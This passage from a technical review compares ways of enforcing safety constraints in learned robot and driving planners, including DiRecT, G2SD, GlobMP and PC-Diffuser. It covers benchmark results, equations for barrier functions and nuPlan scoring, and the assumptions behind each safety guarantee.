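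A simulated test with several robots measured how much this helps. The diffusion model had learned from single robots, and the planner had to keep a whole team from colliding while obeying a speed limit. On a map called Highways, where robots circulate around a central block, Giaretta and colleagues compared DiRecT with a single projection at the end. For twelve robots, these are the shares of generated plans that met every constraint:

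| Speed limit | Projection at the end | DiRecT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.647 (tightest) | 7.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.781 | 92.4% | 100.0% |
| 0.878 (loosest) | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Correcting the plan earlier gave almost no benefit under the loosest limit. Under the tightest limit, correcting it during the second half of denoising raised success from rare to nearly certain, but increased the time per batch of 128 candidate plans from 5.4 seconds to 65.

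The proposition's condition can also fail in practice. On a map with two narrow corridors, twenty robots and the tightest speed limit, only 72.4% of DiRecT's plans met all the constraints. Although the equations treat collision avoidance as a hard constraint, the solver in this test only penalizes collisions. It raises the penalty each round and stops after a fixed number of iterations, so the final plan can still contain collisions.

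The planner can detect such a failure by checking the plan before returning it. But a failed candidate doesn't prove that the problem is infeasible. In all 100 trials on that map, at least one of the 128 candidates avoided collisions, so trying again with different random numbers was better than giving up.

### Safe plans and unsafe rollouts in a maze

In the maze experiment, a small ball had to reach a corner while avoiding obstacles that were absent from the training data. Giaretta and colleagues gave each planner 100 trials. In each trial, the planner produced one 384-step plan, and a simple feedback controller steered the ball along it. The constraints included the obstacles and a linear model of the ball's motion, fitted to about four million recorded transitions. The results below are for the "broad" arrangement of obstacles and include two of the several versions of SafeDiffuser, under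 their original labels.

| Planner | Safe plans | Safe rollouts | Task score | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no constraints | 0% | 0% | 1.60 | 0.3 |
| Gradient guidance | 4% | 4% | 1.59 | 3.6 |
| Projected diffusion | 100% | 22% | 1.12 | 46.4 |
| SafeDiffuser-RoS | 100% | 4% | 1.19 | 149.0 |
| SafeDiffuser-ReS | 100% | 52% | 0.91 | 486.6 |
| DiRecT | 100% | 97% | 1.50 | 17.7 |

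Every plan from projected diffusion and SafeDiffuser avoided the obstacles, but most rollouts still hit one, except with SafeDiffuser-ReS, where about half did. Giaretta and colleagues trace this to plans that strayed far from the training data and often ran through the maze's walls. The written constraints covered the new obstacles and the ball's motion but not the walls, which the network had learned from demonstrations. Enforcing the explicit constraints overrode this implicit one. The ball could not follow a plan through a wall, so it left the path the planner had checked.

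DiRecT kept most of the learned behaviour, with a task score 6% below the unconstrained planner's. It was faster than projection and SafeDiffuser, but more than 50 times slower than planning without constraints. Its three unsafe rollouts came from safe plans, so ordinary tracking error was enough to cause a collision. A margin around each obstacle would reduce such collisions, as it did for the robot that aimed for a distance of 1.16 metres to stay more than 1 metre away.

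A planner can have a high safety rate without completing its task. In a harder "narrow" arrangement, projection produced safe plans in only 42% of trials but safe rollouts in 78%. Its task score was 0.16, against 1.60 without constraints, so the ball probably got stuck before it reached the obstacles. DiRecT had 94% safe rollouts there with a score of 1.62, but each plan took 98 seconds.

All 100 trials used the same start and goal, so the 97% measures reliability on one route. The comparison may also disadvantage the older methods. Giaretta and colleagues added the motion model to each constrained planner and rescaled SafeDiffuser's settings to fit their diffusion model. They report that some versions became unstable with the motion constraints. Two versions of SafeDiffuser scored 4% and 52%, which suggests that such choices strongly affect the results.

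### A robot arm that replans

Giaretta and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to reach a line while keeping its tip away from six pillars. The demonstrations already avoided the pillars, but for the test the team enlarged one pillar and added two barriers that limited sideways movement.

| Planner | Safe rollouts | Reached the line | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no constraints | 6% | 96% | 0.2 |
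| Gradient guidance | 88% | 98% | 6.6 |
| Projected diffusion | 77% | 97% | 1.4 |
| SafeDiffuser-RoS | 37% | 82% | 18.9 |
| DiRecT | 100% | 100% | 0.7 |

Guidance, a soft constraint, failed almost completely in the maze but beat two methods that enforce hard constraints on the arm. The two tasks had different constraints and also used the plan differently. The arm carried out four steps of each 16-step plan before replanning from its current position, so a small error lasted only a few steps. In the maze, the ball had to follow one long plan to the end.

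The results also depend on how the guidance is computed. The version in the table evaluates the predicted finished plan. A version without this prediction produced no safe rollouts and never reached the line.

DiRecT had no failures in 100 trials, all from the same starting position. Even from that position, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

Another experiment, in which pairs of planners pushed a T-shaped block, suggests that a mild constraint reduces task performance only slightly. With the learned policy alone, 65% of plans stayed within a new speed limit. With DiRecT, all of them did. DiRecT's task completion score was 0.924, compared with 0.928 for the policy alone, even with an added objective that kept the two paths apart.

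### When the safety push breaks the motion

The plans through walls are an example of what *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2026) calls manifold rupture. The paper treats the demonstrated trajectories as lying near a thin surface, the data manifold, in the space of all conceivable trajectories. Most points off this surface are motions no robot could perform, such as jumping a metre sideways in a tenth of a second. The network moves a noisy plan toward the surface, but a safety correction may push it away.

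Yang and colleagues derive a condition under which the push wins. Let d be the plan's distance from the surface, f the part of the safety push that points directly away from it, and C the greatest strength of the network's pull. R bounds the combined effect of random noise and the surface's curvature. If

$$d\,(f - C) - \tfrac{1}{2}R > 0$$

then, for small enough denoising steps, the plan's expected squared distance from the surface increases. With d = 0.5, C = 2 and R = 1, this happens for any push stronger than 3.

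The condition doesn't cover a push along the surface. If some demonstrators walked around the spot where the oil now lies, a correction can move the plan toward their path while keeping the plan feasible. Corrections cause trouble when the nearest safe plan is one that nobody would drive.

The G2SD planner applies constraints when it chooses a route, instead of adjusting the plan as the diffusion model generates it. It groups recorded states into clusters and builds a graph with one node per cluster. An edge joins two nodes if some demonstration went from one to the other within a fixed number of steps. Given a new constraint, the planner deletes every node whose representative state violates it and searches for the remaining route with the lowest total edge weight. Weights are lower for short edges and for transitions that demonstrators made often. A diffusion model then fills in the motion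 between consecutive nodes on the route.

In the test, the planners had to travel between random points in a maze with a circular unsafe region near a narrow corner. A plan succeeded if it reached the goal without touching a wall or entering the unsafe region.

| Planner | Success | Hit a wall | Entered the region | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no constraints | 52% | 26% | 21% | 0.7 |
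| SafeDiffuser | 36% | 40% | 23% | 40.7 |
| G2SD | 98% | 2% | 0% | 1.0 |

SafeDiffuser's plans stayed just outside the region, but the robot entered it about as often as it did with no constraint, and it hit walls more often. Adding the safety rule therefore lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance over 100 episodes. Yang and colleagues ran SafeDiffuser from its public code, and their result agrees with the maze experiment in the DiRecT paper. Their test provides little evidence about guidance, because the guided planner had exactly the same success and failure rates as the unguided one. The guidance was apparently too weak to have any effect.

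G2SD's 98% success rate may slightly overstate its performance. Success ranged from 85% to 98% depending on one setting used to train the graph, and the main result uses the best value.

Safety corrections don't always damage the motion. Yang and colleagues also imposed a height limit on simulated walking and hopping robots, which replanned after every action. SafeDiffuser removed the violations from the plans and scored 0.33 on the walking task, against 0.35 for the unconstrained planner. Both scored 0.44 on hopping.

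Deleting nodes is a strict way to impose a rule on the route, but it does not guarantee a safe plan. Two safe nodes can have an unsafe stretch between them, and the diffusion model may swerve into it. Yang and colleagues bound the probability of this for a plan of M segments by

$$2M \exp\left(-\frac{2M\delta^2}{\sigma^2 H}\right)$$

where δ is the smallest safety margin along the route, H is the plan's length and σ measures how much the generated motion wanders. If 2δ²/σ²H = 0.5, the bound is about 0.13 for ten segments and 0.002 for twenty. It assumes that the segments err independently and wander like a random walk with fixed ends. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee complete safety, and they suggest adding a safety filter while the robot moves.

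G2SD can clearly report failure, because its graph search either finds a route or does not. But the search can find only routes made of demonstrated transitions between surviving nodes. If the oil covers every route that people have driven, G2SD will report that no plan exists, even if there is open floor beside the oil.

### Between the sampled times

The planners so far represent a plan as a list of positions and check the constraints at each one. A robot moving at 1 metre per second with checks every half second can pass straight through a pillar 40 centimetres wide, with neither check finding it inside. Amiri, Didari and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence*, close this gap with a method called GlobMP, which plans a continuous curve γ(t). With time rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it solves

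$$\min_{\gamma} \int_0^1 \|\gamma^{(k)}(t)\|^2\,dt \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\gamma(t) - c_j(t)\| \ge r_j, \quad \|\gamma(t) - \rho(t)\| \le \bar{r}$$

at every instant t, with the start and end fixed. The objective rewards smoothness, and k = 2 penalises acceleration. The first constraint keeps the robot at least r_j from the centre c_j of each obstacle, which may be moving. In the last one, ρ is a path proposed by a learned planner, and the robot must stay within r̄ of it.

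GlobMP builds the curve from polynomials, so the clearance from an obstacle is also a polynomial in time. Suppose a robot follows x = 2t − 1, y = 0.1, past an obstacle of radius 0.2 at the origin. The squared distance minus the squared radius is

$$(2t-1)^2 + 0.01 - 0.04 = (2t-1)^2 - 0.03$$

The polynomial reaches its minimum of −0.03 at t = 1/2, so the robot hits the obstacle there. Checks at t = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 miss the collision because the polynomial is positive at all four times. GlobMP requires the polynomial to be nonnegative over the whole interval. When it isn't, the method finds the times of the worst violations and moves the curve until the constraint holds. It then alternates these repairs with steps that make the curve smoother.

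In this design, the generator finishes its proposal before a separate optimisation changes it. DiRecT stays near the learned behaviour by penalising distance from the prediction, whereas GlobMP sets a hard limit, r̄, on that distance. If the learned planner proposes the centre of the corridor (y = 0) and r̄ is half a metre, no curve within the limit can satisfy y ≥ 1 beside the oil. The repair will fail, and someone has to decide whether to raise the limit or stop the robot. If r̄ is one metre, the curve must pass the oil at exactly y = 1.

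Amiri and colleagues prove that the curve's cost approaches the best possible as the number of polynomial pieces grows. The proof assumes that the search starts from a fine grid of candidate curves and repairs each step exactly. The experiments start from rough guesses and use a simpler repair, and Amiri and colleagues state that the theorem covers none of the steering experiments. The check that a finished curve obeys its constraints doesn't depend on the theorem, so a curve can be verified as collision-free even if it isn't the best one.

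### The same benchmark in two papers

The papers on DiRecT and GlobMP report sharply different results for DiRecT on the multi-robot maps. On Conveyor, the map with two narrow corridors, Giaretta and colleagues found that between 90% and 93% of DiRecT's plans for twelve robots met every constraint, depending on the speed limit. Amiri and colleagues took the first plan DiRecT produced for each of ten problems with twelve robots on that map, and none succeeded. GlobMP solved eight of the ten.

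The two tests used different problems. Amiri and colleagues fitted the maps to a real arena of 3.2 by 2 metres, enlarged the robots' radius to 13 centimetres to leave a margin, and drew their own starting points and goals. Robots that barely fit through a corridor in one test may not fit in the other. Each research group also adapted the rival methods itself, and had more reason to tune its own method.

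DiRecT outperforms GlobMP in some tests, even in GlobMP's own paper. In a larger simulated comparison, on the Highways map with the tightest speed limit and 15 or more robots, GlobMP often reached its 300-second time limit and solved at most 30% of the problems, while DiRecT solved all of them. On the Corridor-Bay map with the middle speed limit and nine or more robots, DiRecT solved at least 90% and GlobMP between 60% and 75%. DiRecT's rates count a problem as solved if any of 64 candidate plans succeeds, while GlobMP returns a single plan. This difference hardly mattered on Highways, because nearly all of DiRecT's candidates were feasible.

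These success rates account only for collisions, not for whether the robots obeyed the speed limit or kept to the traffic pattern in the demonstrations. DiRecT's network had learned that pattern. GlobMP used no learned proposal in these tests, so it had no information about the pattern unless someone specified it explicitly.

Amiri and colleagues also ran the twelve-robot plans on real wheeled robots, with the obstacles marked only in software. In the single run on Conveyor, no robot entered an obstacle with GlobMP, while up to five were inside one at once with DiRecT. Both methods completed the runs on Corridor-Bay and on a map of drop-off zones without any overlap.

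### Constraints that are wrong or missing

In its most demanding test, GlobMP steered a humanoid robot with two dexterous hands through four tasks, including a handover, placing a toy and pulling out a tissue. Two large learned policies proposed the movements. Before each attempt, Claude Opus 5.5, a vision-language model, viewed the scene and set constraints, such as zones the hands had to avoid and a minimum grip. GlobMP then adjusted each short sequence of movements to satisfy those constraints. With nine or ten trials per task in each condition, steering matched or raised the success rate on every task. The robot usually succeeded at pulling out the tissue with steering, which it rarely did under the policies alone.

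According to Amiri and colleagues, a wrong choice of constraint changes which feasible curve GlobMP returns but never whether the curve is feasible. This is a fair description of the optimiser, but the curve is guaranteed to satisfy only the constraints the model chose. If the model draws the forbidden zone around the wrong cup, GlobMP will produce a curve that provably avoids that cup but may knock over the other one. The model also defines the zones only once, before the movement starts, so there will be no zone around a person who reaches in later unless the model anticipated this.

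GlobMP enforces even a correct zone only approximately for the hands. The policies command joint angles, and a hand's position depends nonlinearly on all the joints of its arm. GlobMP replaces this relationship with a linear one near the current curve and solves again after each change, so the guarantee for the hands is only as good as that approximation. It enforces limits on the joints themselves, such as the grip, exactly.

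Amiri and colleagues found that the policies failed mostly because the camera images were unlike the training data. A policy might repeat a memorised reach toward a place where the object no longer was. No constraint on the motion can detect this. GlobMP can make the reach smooth and free of collisions, but the hand will still miss the object unless one of the constraints specifies where the object is.

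## Driving planners: traffic rules as a scorer, a training target and a final filter

A driving planner should keep the car from causing a collision or leaving the road, and should make progress without jolting the passengers. Researchers have turned these requirements into formulas and use much the same ones in four ways: to rank finished plans, to steer a learned model with their gradients, to label a network's training data, and to correct a plan before the car follows it. How the formulas are used affects how easily someone can change a rule and how strictly the car obeys it.

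Many of the formulas come from nuPlan, a benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving in four cities. A planner drives a simulated car through 15-second scenes from the recordings and is scored on each. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, calls the scoring an initial proposal, tuned by hand for this dataset and simulator.

### Ranking fifteen candidates

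Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, present PDM-Closed, a planner made entirely of written rules. It finds the lanes that lead to the destination and generates 15 candidates along their centre line. Each candidate combines one of three sideways offsets (a metre left, none, or a metre right) with one of five target speeds, from a fifth of the speed limit to the full limit. A formula for following other vehicles, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets the acceleration:

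$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv the closing speed. The constants a, b and δ determine how sharply the car accelerates and brakes. With PDM-Closed's settings of s₀ = 1 metre and T = 1.5 seconds, a car travelling at 10 metres per second behind another at the same speed has a desired gap s* of 16 metres. The planner treats a red light as a stationary object, so the same formula stops the car there.

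PDM-Closed then simulates four seconds of driving for each candidate, including the controller that converts the path into steering and acceleration. It therefore scores an expected rollout, which guards against choosing a plan the car can't follow. The nuPlan score multiplies one set of terms, M, and takes a weighted average of another, W:

$$\left(\prod_{m\in M} \text{score}_m\right)\times\frac{\sum_{w\in W}\text{weight}_w\,\text{score}_w}{\sum_{w\in W}\text{weight}_w}$$

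With the terms that PDM-Closed uses, this becomes

$$NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits an object such as a traffic cone, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. DDC drops to 0.5 and then to 0 as the car drives further into oncoming traffic. TTC is 1 unless the car would collide within 0.95 seconds if all road users kept their current speed and heading. EP measures progress, and C is 1 if acceleration and similar quantities stay within comfortable limits.

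The full nuPlan score has two more terms, which PDM-Closed omits. It doesn't need the speeding term because its candidates already stay within the limit. It can't use the other, which requires at least 20% of the human driver's progress, because that figure isn't available while driving.

Suppose a cone blocks the lane. A candidate that stops comfortably behind it makes no progress and scores 7/12, or 0.58. A candidate that drives over the cone gets no points for TTC, and the collision halves its score, leaving 0.5 × 7/12, or 0.29. If the weight on progress were raised from 5 to more than 12, hitting the cone would score higher than stopping. Because hitting the cone only halves the score, this rule is a soft constraint, even though it is one of the multiplied terms. Leaving the road scores zero whatever the weights.

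An engineer can add a rule by multiplying the score by another factor. For the oil spill, the factor would be 0 wherever the car's offset is below one metre. The candidates a metre to one side would just satisfy this rule. If the car had to keep two metres away, all 15 candidates would score zero, even if the road were wide enough. The planner's only special response to a bad outcome is to brake hard if its best candidate would collide within two seconds, so a zero for driving through oil would not trigger braking.

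### Predicting the driver and driving the car

nuPlan can test a planner in two ways. In an open-loop test, the simulator moves the car exactly as the human drove it and compares the planner's proposed path with the human's. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the car. The scores below, out of 100, come from Dauner and colleagues and from two later papers that list the same planners: *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* (Steiner, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) and *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025). The closed-loop scores are for simulated traffic that reacts to the car.

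| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Open | Small learned network | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned network | 83 | 55 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with a learned correction | 84 | 92 |

The learned planners predicted the human driver far better than the rule-based planners did, but they drove much worse. PDM-Hybrid shows that the two abilities have little to do with each other. Its network corrects the later part of PDM-Closed's plan, which doubles the open-loop score for predicting the human driver but barely changes how well the planner drives. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which scored both prediction and driving.

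A safe plan can do badly in an open-loop test because it differs from the recorded human drive. A car that drives 2 metres per second slower than the human is 10 metres behind after five seconds, which is more than the 8 metres the test allows. If more than 30% of a planner's proposals exceed the allowed distance, the planner scores zero for the scene.

A learned planner can do well in an open-loop test because its errors never move the car. In closed loop, each error changes where the next plan begins. A network can look accurate by continuing the car's current motion, so Zheng and colleagues leave the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate out of their network's inputs. When they put these back, their planner's closed-loop score on one set of test scenes fell from 89.2 to 78.7.

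PDM-Closed also had an advantage over the learned planners because it ranks its candidates by nearly the same formula as the benchmark. Both PDM-Closed and the simulated traffic also use the Intelligent Driver Model. Its score of 92 therefore partly measures how well it fits this test.

The human drivers did not fully satisfy the written rules either. Their recorded drives, replayed in the simulator, scored 97 for obeying the speed limit and 99 for progress, while PDM-Hybrid scored 100 and 92. Dauner and colleagues point out that progress is measured against drivers who often speed, so a planner that obeys the limit can hardly score 100 for progress.

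### Rules and learning in 2025 and 2026

The gap had narrowed by 2025. Zheng and colleagues tested their learned model, Diffusion Planner, with and without a rule-based refinement step. This step creates several candidates by shifting the model's plan sideways or changing its speed, then scores them much as PDM-Closed does.

| Planner | Standard scenes, recorded traffic | Standard scenes, reactive traffic | Hard scenes, recorded traffic |
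|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 |

The rule-based planner still drove better than the learned model alone on standard scenes, but the learned model scored 11 points higher on a set of hard scenes. Combining the two gave better results than either alone in all three columns.

Some hybrid planners owe most of their score to the rules. GameFormer, a planner that models traffic as a game, scored 79.9 on the standard scenes with its refinement step and 13.3 without it.

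PDM-Closed did less well outside nuPlan. Zheng and colleagues recorded about 200 hours of driving by a small delivery vehicle that also uses bike lanes, and scored planners on this data with the same terms. PDM-Closed got 81.0 and the Diffusion Planner 92.1. Adding refinement to another learned planner, PLUTO, lowered its score from 87.8 to 83.5. Zheng and colleagues blame design choices that fit nuPlan too closely. However, they built both this test and the Diffusion Planner, so they had more reason to get that planner working on it than the others.

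NAVSIM, a related benchmark, uses the PDM scorer as its official measure. *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists PDM-Closed at 89.1 on NAVSIM's first version and the human driver at 94.8. For avoiding collisions, PDM-Closed scored 94.6 and the human scored 100, so PDM-Closed still causes some collisions despite a scoring term that forbids them. Its forecasts of other road users can be wrong, and it has only 15 candidates to choose from. A learned planner in the same paper reached 90.0, but on validation scenes, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

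Learned planners have also adopted the scorer. *Discrete Diffusion for Reflective Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) scores its model's trajectories by multiplying a safety term by a quality term. It describes the rules in the safety term as inviolable, but a crash into a static object receives a score of 0.5, as in nuPlan.

### Adding terms to a learned driving model

The Diffusion Planner jointly generates the car's path for the next eight seconds and the paths of ten nearby vehicles. Zheng and colleagues trained it on a million nuPlan scenes without any written rules. They then added four terms that need no further training, one each to keep the car away from other vehicles, keep it in the drivable area, set a target speed and limit discomfort.

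The method is guidance, as in Diffuser, with the gradient computed at the network's prediction of the finished plan. For each nearby vehicle and time step, the collision term uses

$$\frac{1}{\omega}\,\Psi\!\left(\omega \max\left(1 - \frac{D}{r},\,0\right)\right), \qquad \Psi(x) = e^x - x$$

where D is the distance between the two vehicles' outlines, r is the distance at which the term starts to act, and ω sets its steepness. The slope of Ψ is eˣ − 1. With ω = 1, that slope is zero at distance r, 0.65 at half that distance and 1.72 at contact. The car therefore feels no push from vehicles far away and an increasing one from those nearby. Zheng and colleagues recommend this kind of term because smooth gradients that act only when needed leave the rest of the plan alone. To change the speed, they advise guiding the length of the path, since gradients on speed or acceleration are less stable.

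Errors are also much easier to spot in a written term than in a network's weights. For example, the printed comfort formula penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, when it is below the limit. This is probably a misprint, because the accompanying text describes the opposite.

Each term accounts only for the constraint it specifies. In one scene, a vehicle approached from behind, and the planner with only the collision term steered off the road to avoid it. The collision term had overridden the tendency to stay on the road that the planner learned from demonstrations, much as the pothole cost overrode learned behavior in Deep Imitative Models. Adding the drivable-area term kept the car on the road and still clear of the other vehicle.

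Zheng and colleagues illustrate guidance with individual scenes like this one. Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, later tested collision guidance on the nuPlan scenes in which the unguided Diffusion Planner had collided. The guided planner still collided in 74% of them, and its average score rose from 0 to 0.15 out of 1. Some of this improvement may be luck, because the planner starts from random numbers and might avoid some of the collisions on a second run even without guidance.

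### Teaching a network to predict the score

PDM-Closed needs an accurate map and a list of the objects around the car to compute its score. A network can learn to estimate this score from whatever inputs it has. During training, a program computes the true score of each candidate plan, and the network learns to predict it.

*iPad* (2025) obtains such labels by running the benchmark's own simulator during training. The simulator drives each of the network's proposals for four seconds while the other road users move as they did in the recording. It checks every time step and sets the collision score to 0 if the car's outline overlaps another road user, and the road score to 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. The other labels cover time to collision, comfort and progress.

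The simulator computes these labels from a record of where everyone went. While driving, the network has to predict the scores without that information. Its output is therefore a number between 0 and 1 where the rule would give exactly 0 or 1, so multiplying the scores no longer eliminates every candidate that breaks the rule. Suppose the network gives a fast candidate a collision score of 0.7 and 1 for everything else, and gives a cautious candidate 1 for safety and 0.6 for quality. The planner picks the fast candidate, by 0.7 to 0.6, even though its predicted chance of a crash is about 30%.

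An engineer can correct this without retraining. Squaring the predicted collision score lowers the fast candidate's score to 0.49, so the cautious one scores higher. Requiring a predicted collision score of at least 0.95 would exclude the fast candidate.

The weights on the other terms also remain adjustable. Take two candidates that are equally safe, with the following predicted scores:

| Candidate | TTC | Progress | Comfort | Comfort weight 2 | Comfort weight 1 |
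|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Gentle | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

With the standard weights, the planner picks the gentle candidate. Halving the comfort weight makes it pick the brisk one, without any change to the network.

A rule for which the network has no output is another matter. The first version of NAVSIM uses PDM-Closed's formula without DDC, so its score contains nothing about traffic lights. According to *PlanWAM* (2026), the second version adds compliance with traffic lights and with the direction of traffic, along with terms for lane keeping and two kinds of comfort. *Vault* (2026) writes it as

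$$NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TLC \cdot \frac{5\,(EP + TTC) + 2\,(LK + HC + EC)}{16}$$

where TLC is the traffic-light term. Someone who maintains a written scorer can make this change in a few lines of code. A network trained to predict only the five original scores has no number for red lights, so there is nothing to put a weight on. Its engineers would have to label the training scenes again and retrain it, or check for red lights outside the network. Hydra-MDP, according to Hagedorn and colleagues, is one of the planners that use the outputs of earlier network layers for explicit checks on collisions and the map.

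Training on the score also teaches a network the score's exceptions. iPad's labels ignore collisions that are not the car's fault, such as those that happen while it is stationary. This is reasonable when the recorded traffic can't react, but it means the collision labels don't discourage the network from stopping dead in front of a lorry. In NAVSIM's second version, the evaluator also drops a planner's penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver broke that rule in the recorded scene.

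That exception had to be corrected after release. *Vault* therefore reports results from both the original and corrected evaluators, and compares planners only when the same evaluator scored them. A correction to a scorer takes effect with the next plan, but a network trained on the original labels would keep the error until someone retrained it.

A requirement can also enter training as a penalty on the network's output. Steiner and colleagues compared this with giving the network the information as an input. They gave a traffic-prediction model the planned route, and in a second version also penalised predicted paths that ended away from the route. The route input reduced the error in the car's predicted final position from 0.73 to 0.65 metres, but with the penalty added, the error was 0.68 metres. The penalty therefore did not help in this open-loop comparison, which is weak evidence of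 how either version would drive.

### Correcting the speed and keeping the path

The fourth position is between the learned plan and the car. Ku and Lyu built PC-Diffuser around the Diffusion Planner without changing the planner's weights. Like SafeDiffuser, it uses a control barrier function, but it applies the condition over the time of the drive rather than over the denoising steps. It keeps the car's intended path and changes only how fast the car follows it.

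In each denoising pass, the network predicts the finished plan, including the paths of nearby vehicles. PC-Diffuser lists the vehicles predicted to come close and never removes one from the list. It then simulates the car following the plan one time step at a time. At each step, a controller computes the steering and speed needed to follow the path, and the filter keeps the steering but changes the speed to the nearest value that meets the barrier condition. After the simulation, PC-Diffuser adds noise back to the corrected plan and continues denoising, so the network can adapt the rest of the plan to the new speeds.

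For each vehicle on the list, the barrier function is

$$h = d - d_{safe}$$

where d is the shortest distance between two line segments, each running down the middle of a vehicle from back to front, and d_safe is a margin. Measuring between the vehicles' centres would be simpler but too cautious. A nuPlan car is 5.18 metres long and 2.30 metres wide. A circle large enough to cover its length would forbid two such cars from passing with their centres less than 5.2 metres apart, which rules out most neighbouring lanes. With line segments, the limit for passing side by side is 2.3 metres plus any extra margin.

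If g is the change in h for each metre the car drives along its path, the condition on its speed v is

$$g\,v \ge -\alpha(h)$$

For a stationary vehicle directly ahead, g is −1. With α(h) = 2h, as in the corridor, the car may drive at up to 10 metres per second when h is 5 metres.

Ku and Lyu prove that some speed always satisfies the condition while h is at least zero. If driving forward doesn't reduce the distance, any speed satisfies it. If it does, the car can stop, which makes g·v zero. From this they conclude that a car that starts outside the margin stays outside it.

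### What the certificate assumes

The proof treats a stationary car as safe because the formula for the change in h includes only the planned car's motion. If the planned car stops while an oncoming car approaches at 10 metres per second, h still falls by 10 metres every second, but the formula gives a change of zero. The certificate therefore holds for stationary obstacles, and for moving ones only when their motion doesn't close the gap. The filter does use forecasts of other vehicles' positions at each step, which helps in practice, but the forecasts can be wrong.

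The proof also assumes that the car can reach the chosen speed at once. With α(h) = 2h, a car that follows the limit exactly at 10 metres per second must brake at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the most that good tyres allow on a dry road. With α(h) = h/2, the same car would need to brake at only 5 metres per second squared, but it would have to start braking 20 metres outside the margin. The optimisation that picks the speed contains no limit on braking, so it does not rule out α(h) = 2h.

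The mathematics requires a single pair of closest points on the two segments, a condition that fails only when the segments are parallel. Ku and Lyu therefore call a single pair the usual case, but cars on a multi-lane road drive parallel to each other much of the time.

In practice, the solver also has slack variables, which let it break the condition when it can't find a speed that satisfies it, for example when two cars are already inside the margin. The constraint is therefore soft when it matters most. A nonzero slack can also warn an engineer that the filter did not meet its condition. Ku and Lyu use the slack only to study the method, but a car could use it to trigger an emergency response.

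### With and without the filter

Ku and Lyu's main test uses the 68 scenes in which the Diffusion Planner collided, about 7% of the standard set, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car. They compared several additions to this planner, including MPC-CBF, which plans several steps ahead under barrier conditions and can change the steering as well as the speed.

| Addition to the planner | Collisions | Score (0 to 1) |
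|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.00 |
| Collision guidance | 74% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, best of three versions | 79% | 0.15 |
| MPC-CBF | 79% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser without realistic vehicle motion | 21% | 0.30 |
| PC-Diffuser, applied once at the end | 17% | 0.47 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10% | 0.59 |

The rival methods' percentages fit a set of 70 scenes better than one of 68, but the differences between methods are too large for this to matter. Even the weakest version of PC-Diffuser did far better than the rivals. All three versions keep the learned path, which suggests that keeping it matters more than the details of the filter.

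In a left turn across traffic, the planner hit an oncoming car both with and without guidance. SafeDiffuser produced a path that no car could drive. MPC-CBF avoided the collision by swerving into the oncoming lane, which its barrier condition did not forbid. PC-Diffuser waited for the oncoming cars and then turned along the planned path.

Scenes chosen for collisions can't show whether the filter makes ordinary driving worse. On all the standard scenes, PC-Diffuser raised the average score from 0.83 to 0.88. An increase from 0 to 0.59 in 7% of the scenes would account for about 0.04 of that, so the average elsewhere barely changed. On the hard scenes, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.78. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 0.92 on the standard scenes and 0.75 on the hard ones, so it was still ahead of the filtered planner on standard scenes but slightly behind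 on hard ones.

Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining 10% of collisions to simulated traffic that sometimes closes in on the car from all sides, leaving no escape. This explanation is plausible, but the certificate's assumptions about other vehicles would also allow such collisions in real traffic.

Filtering in every pass makes planning five times slower, at two plans per second, so a car moving at 10 metres per second travels five metres between plans. Applying the filter once at the end takes only 50% longer than running the planner alone, but the collision rate rises from 10% to 17%.

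PC-Diffuser's filter covers only collisions. An engineer could add red lights by treating them as stationary objects, as PDM-Closed does, because a car can obey a red light by slowing down. Correcting a plan that runs off the road requires different steering, which PC-Diffuser never changes, so staying on the road still depends on what the network learned.

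## Vision-language-action robots: safety trained into the weights or attached outside

PC-Diffuser can filter a car's plan because the driving model supplies a path and a forecast for each nearby vehicle, but a vision-language-action model supplies neither. It takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and outputs motor commands, often a few at a time. The images and the instruction enter one shared network, whose visual part has typically learned about objects from large collections of captioned pictures before any robot training (Gao et al.).

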